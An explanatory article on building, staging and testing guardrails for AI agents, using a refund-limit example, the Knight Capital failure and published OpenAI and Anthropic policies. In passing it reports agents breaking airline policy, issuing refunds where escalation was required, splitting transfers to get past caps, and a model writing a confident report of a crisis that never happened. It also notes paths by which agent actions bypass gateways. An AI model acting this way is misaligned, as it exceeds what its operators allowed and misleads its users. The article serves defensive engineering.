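# Shipping an unfinished AI guardrail: how teams test it and decide when it may block

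## What a guardrail does, and the stages between a written rule and a blocking one

A guardrail is a check outside an AI model that can block, change or redirect what goes into the model, what comes out of it, or what it does. Many guardrails are used with agents, which are systems in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a booking database or a payment service. Companies often put their policy in the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, while the tools carry out any well-formed request. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested this arrangement on a benchmark of airline customer service, with a mid-sized open model as the agent. Of the agent's calls that changed a record, 66.3% broke the airline's policy, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the clause about customer confirmation. The share fell to 2.6% when they put a guardrail of fixed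 rules in front of the tools.

A guardrail can sit before the model, after it, or between an agent and its tools. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* calls these input, output and tool guardrails. In OpenAI's toolkit for agents, however, an input guardrail runs alongside the model by default to save time. The model may therefore have already run tools when the guardrail triggers, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. A developer who wants the check to finish first has to turn off the parallel mode.

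A guardrail's position limits what it can catch. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber runs on customer-facing agents. It checks requests and final answers but not the actions in between, such as moving money when an agent has access to payments. A check on those actions has to sit between the agent and its tools. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, March 2026) announces a commercial product that does this. Its gateway intercepts each tool request and compares it with rules that compliance staff can edit without changing the agent's code.

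A tool guardrail can also help an agent correct a blocked call. In a case from *LedgerAgent* (2026), an agent tried to refund an order to a credit card that hadn't been used to pay for it. The guardrail blocked the call and returned the reason to the model. The customer then accepted a refund to the original gift card, and the corrected call went through.

### Fixed rules and classifiers

A deterministic guardrail applies fixed rules, so the same input and recorded state always produce the same verdict. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes it as a function that takes the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, and returns either allow or reject. Anyone can read the function and rerun it on an old case to reproduce the verdict.

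A classifier is a trained model that returns a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. A sample rule in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* blocks a message when a content filter's confidence that it is violent exceeds 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would block more messages, some of them harmless. Whether a team needs a classifier or a fixed rule depends largely on the policy. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of an assistant that sends email and money. Simple addition can show whether a transfer exceeds a daily cap, but deciding whether an email contains personal information requires interpreting the text, and any judge that does this can make mistakes. Pal and colleagues add that fixed rules are hard to extend across many different agents and often fail on attacks that are new or depend on context.

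A fixed check gives the same result every time it runs on the same calls, but that result can be wrong. Reddy and colleagues tried five fixed checks on the airline benchmark and compared every block with the benchmark's reference solution. The check on cancellations blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The check on baggage changes blocked 42, but 40 of those were changes that the reference solution also makes, so blocking them was an error.

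Yu and colleagues had a language model translate written policies into rules, and some of the rules blocked actions they should have allowed. A telecom policy required a check that the bill was overdue before any payment request. The resulting rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. It would have refused 47 of 49 requests in recorded conversations that the agent had handled successfully. Another rule, meant to make users log in before anything else, blocked every tool until login, including the two lookup tools that perform the login. These mistakes are also easy to make by hand. One version of OpenAI's manual has a sample check against maths homework with its condition reversed, so it blocks everything except maths homework; the newer guide corrects it. A reader can find such a mistake in the text of a rule, but not by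 reading a classifier's weights.

Even a policy written in a formal language can misstate the original rule. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. Agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guardrail and none with it. But a call counted as forbidden only if the Lean version of the policy forbade it, so the result is only as reliable as the translation into Lean.

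### A refund rule that errs in both directions

For example, a customer-service agent might issue refunds under a policy that no customer gets more than $200 without human approval, except to reverse a duplicate charge. An engineer turns this into a fixed rule that checks each refund call separately and blocks any call above $200 that lacks an approval. The rule lets through two unapproved $150 refunds to the same customer, which together exceed the limit, and blocks an unapproved $300 reversal of a duplicate charge, which the policy allows.

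Published rules look much like this one. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* describes a refund tool whose only input is an amount, and a rule that permits each call below $1,000. The tutorial then tests the rule with one call for $500 and one for $2,000. Neither test covers a customer who asks for $600 twice and gets $1,200. This isn't a defect in the tutorial, which aims only to limit single refunds, but it would be in a shop whose policy capped each customer's total.

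*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in a test. The operator asked for a $1,200 refund from an agent whose role allowed at most $500 per call. No refund above $500 went out, but nine times the agent issued one within the cap, although the workflow called for escalation. Stopping those refunds would have required another rule about approvals, such as one that checks for the customer's recorded acceptance or a manager's authorisation.

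Repairing the $200 rule takes more than better wording. Ray works through a cap on the total that any one recipient can receive in a day. The guardrail keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a new transfer only if

total so far + new amount ≤ cap.

With a cap of $200, the second refund of $150 fails because the two refunds total $300. Ray proves more generally that, given reliable data, a deterministic guardrail can enforce a policy only if its recorded state is enough to tell, at every step, whether the history so far is still acceptable. A rule without memory therefore cannot enforce a cap on a total, however carefully someone writes it. Ray's cap also applies to a single day. The refund policy doesn't specify a period, so somebody has to choose one before an engineer can write the code.

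Checking the exception for duplicate charges requires different data, the record of what the customer paid. In the *LedgerAgent* case, a general check that the credit card belonged to the customer let the refund through, and only a rule that read the order's payment history caught the problem.

### Counting the errors

Each refund call falls into one of four cells.

| | Guardrail blocks the call | Guardrail lets the call through |
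|---|---|---|
| Policy forbids the call | Correct block: a $300 refund for a late parcel, with no approval | Missed violation: the second of two $150 refunds |
| Policy allows the call | False block: a $300 reversal of a duplicate charge | Correct pass: a single $80 refund |

Recall is the share of all violations that the guardrail blocks. Precision is the share of blocked calls that are violations. The base rate is the share of all calls that are violations. Suppose a day's traffic consists of the four calls in the table and the first $150 refund, which was within the policy when the agent made it. Two of the five calls are violations, so the base rate is 40%. The guardrail blocks one of the two violations, so recall is 50%, and one of its two blocks is correct, so precision is also 50%. Real base rates are usually far lower, and when violations are rare, a guardrail can judge nearly every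 call correctly and still block more legitimate calls than violations.

Precision and recall need different evidence. Reddy and colleagues needed only the blocked calls to calculate the baggage check's precision, which was 5% (2 correct blocks out of 42). Calculating recall also requires finding the violations that the check missed.

### Five stages

Several stages separate a written refund policy from a guardrail that stops every bad refund, and engineers may say they "have" a guardrail at any of them.

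1. Written: the policy exists, perhaps with a specification of what the guardrail must allow and block, and no code runs.
2. Stubbed: the software contains a placeholder with the name and form of the check, which does not yet do its work. A typical stub returns "allow" every time.
3. Observing: the check runs on live traffic and logs its verdicts, and the system does not act on them. Engineers also call this observe-only or shadow mode.
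4. Blocking for some traffic: the verdicts count for one team, one pilot group or a small share of customers.
5. Blocking for all traffic.

Commercial products have settings for the later stages. AWS lets a customer set a rule to "log only", and Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes an "inspect only" option that detects offending requests to its Gemini models without blocking them. The company gateway described in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) always tracks usage, and administrators turn on enforcement separately, for everyone or for one pilot at a time.

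Each rule has its own stage. A sample listing in AWS's manual shows one engine with a refund limit that blocks and a violence filter that only logs. A rule can also move back to an earlier stage, and an operator can return a blocking rule to logging with one command.

### "Partly implemented" and "evaluated"

A team that calls its guardrail partly implemented may mean that some rules are missing. The refund guardrail, for example, lacks a running total and the exception for duplicate charges, but the parts that exist work as designed.

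A rule can also be complete but have no effect because nothing acts on its verdict. AWS has one switch for each rule and another for the whole engine, and the engine's switch takes precedence, so a refund limit marked "active" blocks nothing while its engine only logs. In the sample listing, even the violence filter that only logs has the status "ACTIVE", because that field does not describe enforcement. A separate guardrails library from OpenAI produces a similar effect by accident. By default, if a guardrail cannot run, for example because someone mistyped a model's name, the library reports that the guardrail did not trigger, and the system carries on. From the outside, this looks the same as a stub. To guard against this sort of confusion, the gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* reports the saved version of the rules separately from the version it enforces.

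A guardrail may also lack coverage, because some traffic never passes through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect. The simplest gateway they analyse reliably checks only one, tool calls sent over HTTP. Whether it checks a few others depends on how the engineers connected the parts. An agent that can run shell commands might reach a payment service without going through the gateway. Five of the 15 paths bypass every design they consider except monitoring in the operating system's kernel. Much of this analysis is derived rather than tested, since the test workload used only four paths, but OpenAI documents similar gaps in its own toolkit. Its input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and its tool guardrails do not cover built-in tools such as the shell.

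The word "evaluated" is just as vague. It can mean that someone tested the guardrail offline, as Yu and colleagues did when they replayed their rules over recorded conversations, or that someone observed it on live traffic. AWS, for example, counts the live requests on which a logging rule would have changed the decision. This count doesn't show whether the changes would have been right, so AWS advises customers to label a sample of requests to find out.

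Someone may also have measured the errors while the guardrail was blocking. Ray shows that results without blocking may not predict results with it, because a block changes what the agent does next. An agent whose $300 refund is refused may try $150 twice, a sequence unlikely to appear in logs from the observing stage. Reddy and colleagues saw a simpler effect on one airline task, where the agent ran into the same refusal repeatedly and failed all five attempts.

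### Two decisions

A team with an unfinished guardrail has to decide when to let it block. Starting early risks false blocks, such as refusing to refund a customer's duplicate charge. The relevant evidence is about the guardrail itself, and the people judging it are rarely neutral. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), which describes a monitoring tool for a working agent, reports that the people who built the tool also decided whether to act on its verdicts, so they fixed their criteria before they looked at the data.

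Whether the agent may serve customers before then is a separate decision. Allowing it risks violations, since a guardrail that only observes stops none of them. The two decisions are easy to confuse because the observing stage needs live traffic. Uber's guardrail first ran on production traffic without enforcing its verdicts, and Pal and colleagues used what it recorded to extend the list of requests the agent should accept. By then, somebody had decided that the agent could run without that guardrail's protection.

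A team can also release the agent with a different control in place. OpenAI's toolkit can pause a run at a sensitive tool call until a person approves or rejects it. For the refund agent, a person would review every refund until the engineers had built the running total and the duplicate-charge lookup, and customers would wait longer for their money.

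## Written rules with no working code behind them

A stub usually begins as sensible engineering. The team building the refund agent may want to settle how the refund tool will call the guardrail before anyone has written the code that keeps the running total. An engineer adds a function called "check refund limit" that takes the customer, the order and the amount and always returns "allow", so colleagues can connect their own parts to it. If the agent goes live before anyone finishes the function, a second $150 refund to the same customer goes out despite the policy.

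### From the policy to a refused refund

Five things have to work for the guardrail to stop that refund. The specification has to state the limit. A function has to add up the customer's refunds and compare the total with the limit. The refund tool has to call that function before it moves any money, and the live system's configuration has to turn the rule on. The tool then has to stop the refund when the function returns "block". If any of these fails, the result for customers is the same as having no guardrail, and few of these failures produce an error message.

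A function that always returns "allow" is the easiest break to find, because anyone who opens the file can see it. Other functions do nothing for less obvious reasons. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied failures in a personal-assistant agent that Wu designed and operates. One program in that system ran hundreds of small checks on the system's own rules and read the code for each check from a settings file. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name from the one the program read, so the program ran empty strings instead. Running an empty string in Python does nothing and raises no error, so all 67 counted as passes. Both that paper and its follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, report that this went on for months. The system had 827 checks by the end of the first study. The developers noticed the fault only when they deliberately broke something to test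 a new check and the check still passed.

In another case, an automated tool added a line to eight scripts, but none of them loaded the library the line needed, so it crashed in all eight. The surrounding code failed open, meaning it carried on when the check broke, so every script skipped its new validation step. The tests and syntax checks passed throughout.

A sound function also does nothing if the live system never calls it, or calls it in the wrong mode. The assistant had a program to detect damage to its store of notes. In one mode it recorded the store's current state as a baseline, and in the other it compared the store with that baseline. The live system ran it only in recording mode. If something had emptied the store, the program would have recorded the empty store as its new baseline and reported it intact the next morning, according to *Mechanizing the User's Eye*. The same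 study describes an alert that was meant to fire when the language models failed completely. It searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written, but its test passed because the test supplied the phrase itself.

Settings and verdicts can also get lost. A monitoring tool in the same system had a setting that let its verdicts affect quality scores and alert a person, but the script that launched the tool never loaded the file containing that setting. In an incident Wu describes, the summary of the daily checks counted only those with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the summary reported that all the rules held while some of the checks weren't running. A refund tool with this flaw would look only for "block" and pay out whenever the guardrail returned "error".

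Some checks are written down but not built. The assistant's documentation described a weekly monitor for upgrades to the software the assistant relied on, but for four months the monitor had no scheduled job, no deployed program and no way to send an alert.

### Who noticed the failures

Wu's study covers eight weeks, from 9 April to 2 June 2026. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which collected material and sent summaries to its user by chat. The study included incidents that reached the live system, persisted for a time while every automated indicator was green, and ended with a full written analysis. Twenty-two incidents met these criteria, and they went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests (automated tests of single pieces of code) as well as the 827 checks. People discovered about 70% of the failures by reading what the system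 had sent. For example, the user might remark that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived.

Some of the 22 incidents do not involve stubs. In one, a language model received captured error messages in place of source material and wrote a confident report on a crisis at Hugging Face that had not happened. The largest group, with eight incidents, is closest to the refund agent's problem and covers steps that nobody carried out and diagnostic tools that could not inspect what they were meant to. One daily job was complete, tested and on the official list of jobs, but nobody had added it to the machine's schedule, so it never ran and left no log to examine. A pre-release check searched for only one of the two relevant warnings, and a helper script showed a green tick even when the machine had rejected the new schedule.

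The 70% is approximate. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, the Anthropic model that also helped write the system and drafted the paper, and no outsider checked their labels. As Wu acknowledges, the share for unit tests is near zero partly because a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. A separate review of the first 15 incidents gives better evidence about the automated checks. The checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them and given a partial warning of two. The checks that the developers added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that sort of fault. Passing many checks therefore gives little assurance about faults that nobody has thought of, such as a guardrail that runs an empty string.

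Reading the output may work less well for a guardrail. The assistant's user wanted the digests, and so noticed when they were missing. But a customer who has received $300 in two parts has no reason to complain, and the guardrail's log shows two ordinary approvals. To catch this, somebody would have to compare the actual refunds with the policy.

### Why a stub can be worse than a known gap

A team that knows it has no limit on total refunds can take precautions, such as having a person approve each refund or giving the agent only a small budget. A stub makes these precautions seem unnecessary. The manager sees "refund limit" on a list of finished features and ends the manual approvals. An engineer designing a fraud monitor leaves out checks for repeated refunds, assuming the guardrail handles them. The system now has less protection than it would if the limit had not been listed.

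Tests may not expose the mistake. The most natural first test sends an $80 refund and expects "allow", which is what the stub returns. More careful tests can share the developers' wrong assumptions. Wu describes a function that looked for a list of approved components in three places, all of them wrong on the live machine. Finding no list, it ran without the filter for five days. Its tests passed because they put the file where the developers expected it to be. In a later incident, 12 tests passed on input with a heading format that the live program never produced.

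The dashboard adds to the false confidence, because zero blocked refunds in a month may mean that no one broke the policy, that the check never ran, or that it couldn't read the data it needed. The longest silence in Wu's study lasted 60 days, while the operating system was blocking a backup. The operating system also denied access to some of the tools the developers used to investigate. These tools returned empty output, which was recorded as "normal". The developers have since made the tools report denied access separately. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* gives a similar example, in which two performance measures that nobody had ever taken counted as satisfactory because of a placeholder value.

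The danger continues when an engineer replaces the stub. The refund tool already calls the function and the setting is already "on", so the new code starts blocking as soon as it is deployed, without first going through a stage where it only observes. If it lacks the exception for duplicate charges, it will block legitimate refund claims, and the customers making them will be the first to find out.

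Wu's incidents support this argument's claims about tests and dashboards, but they offer less evidence that people relax other precautions because a control appears to exist. A case from stock trading shows more closely how reviewers can accept a control that cannot stop anything.

### Knight Capital's $2 million limit

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes how a trading firm sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

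Knight's 33 Account temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had given the account a $2 million position limit but had not linked it to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. That morning, unmatched trades accumulated in the account while the program that sent orders to the market kept sending more. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Knight already used this kind of link elsewhere in the firm, where some trading strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

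Senior staff saw large positions building up in the account when the market opened, but their main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had taken place. It could not stop an order, sent no alerts, and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the positions came from.

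The unintended orders came from Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent out small orders to fill a customer's larger one, and a counter stopped it once the larger order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, the function could not detect that an order was complete, much as the refund rule cannot detect that a customer has already received $150. In 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete the old function at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. When 212 customer orders with this setting reached that server, Power Peg started sending orders and did not stop. During the emergency, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers,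 which activated Power Peg there as well.

Power Peg was abandoned code rather than an unfinished stub, but the two carry one similar risk. In both cases, changing a setting can activate a function that nobody has tested in the current system.

Knight's own reviews had missed these weaknesses. A new rule required brokers to have controls that prevent orders beyond pre-set limits, and in 2011 the compliance department assessed whether Knight met it. The department largely listed existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, it did not consider that the monitoring tool could not prevent an order. Staff also disagreed about whether some later review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. On the day itself, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the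 error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages.

An automatic limit would not have removed the faulty code. According to the SEC, a second check of the deployment could have averted the accident, and Knight was slow to recognise and contain it partly because its limit was not linked to its orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the regulator's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

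### Published AI policies that run ahead of the systems

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies before they had everything needed to carry them out. Both policies are broader than a guardrail specification. OpenAI's covers how its models should behave, and Anthropic's covers which safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases a model with dangerous capabilities. Readers still need to know which statements in each policy the company can already carry out.

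OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats this and gives several reasons. Training may lag behind a new version of the Spec or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it. No training can cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead.

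OpenAI has also measured how often its models follow its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 short test conversations for 225 clauses, fewer than three per clause. GPT-5 Thinking, itself one of the models under test, graded each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or a 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. A model may follow a clause in one conversation and break it in the next, so GPT-5.4 Thinking's 13% failure rate doesn't mean that 13% of the clauses are unenforced. Guo and Wolfe also caution against reading much into the absolute scores, because the test does not weight clauses by their importance or by how often they come up. The conversations contain only text and simple everyday requests. OpenAI measures agents' behaviour separately and internally, so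 the published scores don't directly show how an agent with a refund tool would behave.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left ASL-4 for later, an approach the company compared to building an aeroplane while flying it. Anthropic committed to defining the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

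Anthropic dropped this commitment in March 2025, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it released Claude 4 and reached ASL-3. The March version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), filled part of the gap by defining a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic expects such models to require ASL-4 safeguards, but it left the content of those safeguards to "a future update", due before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold.

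Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the newer policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 that the 2023 promise had included, and questioned the worth of a commitment that a company can withdraw without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that changes follow a defined process and need board approval. The changelog records the change, but the website summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions only the new commitment, not the one it replaced. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and its version history up to that May does not list a definition of ASL-4 among the changes.

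The same page shows how hard it can be to separate plans from working controls. In October 2024 Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 safeguards while its teams were still building them, and called the descriptions non-binding. It gave a long list of security measures it planned to implement, then said many were already in place, without marking which. Anthropic also admitted that it had replaced some "placeholder tasks" in its tests of model autonomy, although the policy didn't make clear who could replace them or whether doing so required an official change to the text.

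### Publishing early, with a status for every clause

A specification can be worth publishing before the code is ready. OpenAI argues that a public text helps outsiders tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a mistake or intended, and reports that public criticism has led to many changes. Inside the company, the document gives researchers, lawyers and product staff a common vocabulary, and writing the trade-offs down precisely makes disagreements easier to settle. Anthropic defended its early policy by arguing that detailed rules for much more capable models would almost certainly have gone out of date. On the refund team, a support worker who reads the draft could point out that it does not exempt duplicate charges, or ask what period the $200 limit covers, before an engineer has written any code.

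It is better to annotate each clause than to hold the specification back until the code is complete, which would lose these benefits. Each clause would list its current status, a test of the finished behaviour, and a default for what happens if the live system reaches the clause before it is ready. The refund policy might then look like this.

| Clause | Status | Test, and result today | Default until finished |
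|---|---|---|---|
| One refund above $200 needs a person's approval | Working | $300 for a late parcel, without approval, must not go out. Passes | None needed |
| A customer's refunds may not total more than $200 without approval | Stub | Of two $150 refunds, the first must go out at once and the second must wait. Fails | A person approves every refund |
| The total covers a set period | Undecided | No test until the policy's owner chooses a period | Count all past refunds once the running total exists |
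| Reversing a duplicate charge needs no approval | Not written | A $300 reversal of a recorded duplicate must go out at once. Fails | A person checks the payment record |

The tests for the unfinished clauses have to fail until the code for them is written. A function that always allows would send out both $150 refunds and fail the second clause's test. The temporary default fails the same test because it also holds back the first refund. Most testing tools let an engineer mark such a test as an expected failure so it doesn't hold up other work, and some can raise an error if it unexpectedly passes. The engineer then has to find out why it passed and update the test's status. Each test should run from the agent's request through to the payment service, under the same settings as the live system. A test that calls only the function would not detect that the refund tool never calls it.

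It helps to test each rule with both cases that comply with it and cases that break it. A test of the refund limit that includes only forbidden refunds would pass a guardrail that blocks everything. When preparing their conversations, Guo and Wolfe similarly wrote sample responses that people labelled as compliant or not, and confirmed that the grading notes separated the two.

The default is a business decision as well as a technical one. Sending every refund to a person protects the limit but makes the customer with an $80 claim wait. The company might prefer to let refunds below $50 through, knowing that someone could collect several. That choice is defensible if the company has written it down and someone with authority over the policy has accepted the risk. If an engineer sets the default to "allow" just to get the program running, the engineer is making that choice for the company without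 telling anyone.

A status table can itself fall out of date. Knight's written description of its controls omitted one of its trading desks until July 2012, although that desk had already had trading errors. Wu's system now compares its list of declared jobs and services with what is actually running. For each part of the list, the comparison only reported differences at first, and could correct them automatically after a week with none. An early version made corrections during audits, but a bug created duplicate schedule entries three times, so audits now only report differences.

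Wu's limited record suggests that automatic checks work better than relying on people to remember a lesson. The developers had fixed a missing library in one script by hand, but two days later the automated tool repeated the mistake in the eight scripts that skipped validation. After the developers turned a lesson into a scan of all the code, Wu recorded no recurrence of the fault it checked for, though the study lasted only eight weeks and covered a single system.

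## Testing a fixed rule before it meets users

Once engineers have replaced the refund stub with working code, they can find most of its mistakes before customers do. The first version of the rule blocks any refund call above $200 that lacks a person's approval. Because the rule is deterministic, engineers can repeat every test exactly, and a single failure proves a fault. They can test the rule in several ways, but the simplest tests miss a refund split into two payments.

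### Tests of one call at a time

The simplest method is to write example calls for every clause of the specification. For the refund policy, four calls could be an $80 refund, a $300 refund for a late parcel with a person's approval, the same refund without approval, and a $300 reversal of a duplicate charge. The first version of the rule gets only the last call wrong, which shows that it lacks the exception for duplicate charges. This method finds a missing exception only if someone remembers to write a call for that clause.

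Mistakes are common at the exact limit, so engineers also test the values on either side of it. The policy requires approval for more than $200, so $200.00 should go out without approval and $200.01 should wait for it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a mistake of this kind. The stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the sample rule permits only amounts below 500. It would refuse a refund of exactly $500, an error that tests at $100 and $900 would miss.

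A sample refund tool from AWS accepts only whole numbers, so a refund of $200.01 can cause trouble. If the number means dollars, some part of the software has to reject or round the amount, and if it means cents, a limit of 200 blocks everything above $2. The gateway also gives whole numbers and decimals different types, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, so a team that changes the tool to accept decimals has to recheck the rule's comparison.

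The policy doesn't cover refunds in other currencies. A rule that compares only the numbers lets through a refund of 200 pounds, which is worth more than $200, and blocks one of 5,000 yen, which is worth far less. To write the test, somebody has to decide whether the guardrail should convert the amount, and at what rate, or send every foreign-currency refund to a person.

Engineers should also test requests with missing fields. Cedar, the policy language behind AWS's agent gateway, ignores any rule that causes an error, for example by reading a field that the request lacks. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a validator that catches such rules in advance, as long as requests keep to their declared format. Without the validator, if a rule that permits refunds fails, Cedar refuses the refund, because it denies anything that no rule permits. But if a rule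 that forbids refunds fails, another rule may allow the refund.

None of these tests can expose the split refund. When a customer has no earlier refunds, the running total is zero, so a correct rule and the faulty one make the same comparison. Single-call tests with new customers would therefore all pass, however many the team ran. The fault appears only when a test sends a second refund to the same customer.

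### Generated sequences

Property-based testing uses generated calls instead of hand-picked ones. An engineer states a property that must always hold, and a program generates thousands of random cases to look for one that breaks it. For the refund limit, the property is that no sequence of calls pays one customer more than $200 without approval, not counting reversals of duplicate charges.

A guardrail that blocks every refund also has this property, so the engineer needs a second one. If a whole sequence of refunds complies with the policy, the guardrail must let every refund in it through. Ray calls the first property soundness and the second transparency, and considers a guardrail effective only if it has both.

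Suppose each generated case consists of two unapproved refunds to one customer, with amounts spread evenly between $0 and $300. The first version of the rule allows both refunds if neither exceeds $200, but the policy forbids the pair if they total more than $200. Both conditions hold in two cases out of nine, so 20 random cases would have a more than 99% chance of exposing the fault. But if the program chose the customer for each refund at random from 10,000 accounts, the two refunds would rarely go to the same person, and only one pair in 45,000 would expose the fault. The engineer therefore has to design the generator with likely faults in mind.

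A language model can also generate the sequences. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a test in which a model plays an attacker who splits a transfer into smaller ones, such as two of 300. The guardrail adds up only the numbers from each request, so a claim that the second transfer is unrelated to the first can't change the total.

A running total fixes the rule for refunds that arrive one after another, but agents also make tool calls in parallel. An InfoQ article (2026) on AWS's newer policy language notes that a rule can work when calls run one at a time and still fail when they overlap. If two $150 refunds arrive together, both checks may read a total of $0 before either payment raises it, and the customer gets $300.

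The usual repair is to reserve the money before paying it. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for AI agents, separates a preliminary check from a reservation. The check rejects operations that can't fit the budget but reserves nothing for those that can. Before an operation starts, the reservation sets aside the most it could use. The runtime releases the reservation if the operation definitely never began. If the outcome is unclear and the runtime has no better measurement, it counts the full amount as used. A refund guardrail built this way would keep counting a $150 refund against the customer's limit after the payment service timed out, until someone confirmed that no money had moved. To test this, a team needs to send two refunds at the same moment and make a payment time out halfway.

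### A second implementation

In a differential test, engineers write the rule twice and run the same generated cases through both versions. The second version can be slow and simple. For the refund limit, it could add up the customer's whole payment history at every call instead of keeping a running total. Any disagreement means that at least one version is wrong. The test exposes the split refund if the second version counts past payments and the cases include repeated refunds. If both versions looked only at the current call, they would agree and the test would miss the split refund.

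A differential test can also reveal a gap in the policy, such as the missing time period for the $200 limit. If one engineer's version resets the total at midnight and the other's counts back 24 hours, the two will produce different results for a $150 refund at 11 p.m. followed by another at 1 a.m.

### Sabotage

A test that cannot fail is useless, so engineers can disable a check on purpose to confirm that something it should catch then gets through and that a test fails as a result. On the refund team, an engineer would delete the line that adds each refund to the running total and rerun the tests. If they all still pass, none of them tests the total.

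Programmers call the systematic version mutation testing. A program makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one planted fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of valid mutants that at least one test detects. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) applies this method to agents' instructions. Engineers learn nothing from a mutant that behaves exactly like the original, so TDAD first runs a probe to confirm that the planted fault changes the agent's behaviour. The 13% of planned faults that failed this check didn't count towards the score.

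Deliberately adding faults to a system reveals weaknesses in its tests that coverage figures miss. Coverage measures how much of the system the tests ran, but not whether they would catch a mistake in it. According to *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), tests can exercise every agent, every permitted tool and every forbidden tool in a workflow and still miss realistic faults.

*Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that uses several language models to turn written policies into access-control rules. Its developers tested their verifier by planting eight kinds of error in the rules, with 30 instances of each kind per dataset. The verifier missed every instance of one kind because they had shipped it without the necessary check, and nobody had noticed. Adding the check raised detection of that kind from 0% to 100% and caused no failures on the unaltered rules. On a second suite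 of planted errors, the repaired verifier still missed about a quarter.

When a team sabotages a guardrail to check its tests, the tests should also check the reason for each refusal. Otherwise, a test that expects the guardrail to refuse a second $150 refund may pass because the guardrail refused it over a mistyped order number. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by storing, for each planted fault, the smallest case that exposes it and the reason the system should give for rejecting that case.

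Engineers can deliberately break the policy as well as the code. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) deletes a clause from an airline agent's policy, such as the 24-hour cancellation rule, and looks for a drop in the share of test scenarios that pass. Only scenarios that involve the clause can change. If 3 of 90 scenarios concern duplicate charges, deleting the duplicate-charge exception can lower the pass rate by at most 3.3 percentage points, which a team could easily mistake for noise. A fixed rule produces no noise, and engineers can check the three results directly.

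Settings need the same testing, because a rule that is switched off checks nothing. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* enables every spending rule when it is created, since a cap that someone forgot to enable would silently do nothing. Sabotaging the code can't reveal a clause that nobody implemented, though. For example, the first version of the refund rule doesn't keep a total, so there is no line of code for that to delete.

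### Proof

A proof covers every possible sequence of calls, including those that no generator would produce. The proof for the refund limit is short if the guardrail keeps a running total. The total starts at $0, and the guardrail allows an unapproved refund only if the total plus the new amount is at most $200. A total within the limit before a call is therefore still within it afterwards, and by induction the same is true after any number of calls.

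The same argument fails for the first version of the rule. If the total is at most $200 and the new refund is at most $200, the argument guarantees only that the new total is at most $400, and two refunds of $200 reach that amount. An engineer who attempts the proof therefore finds the split refund.

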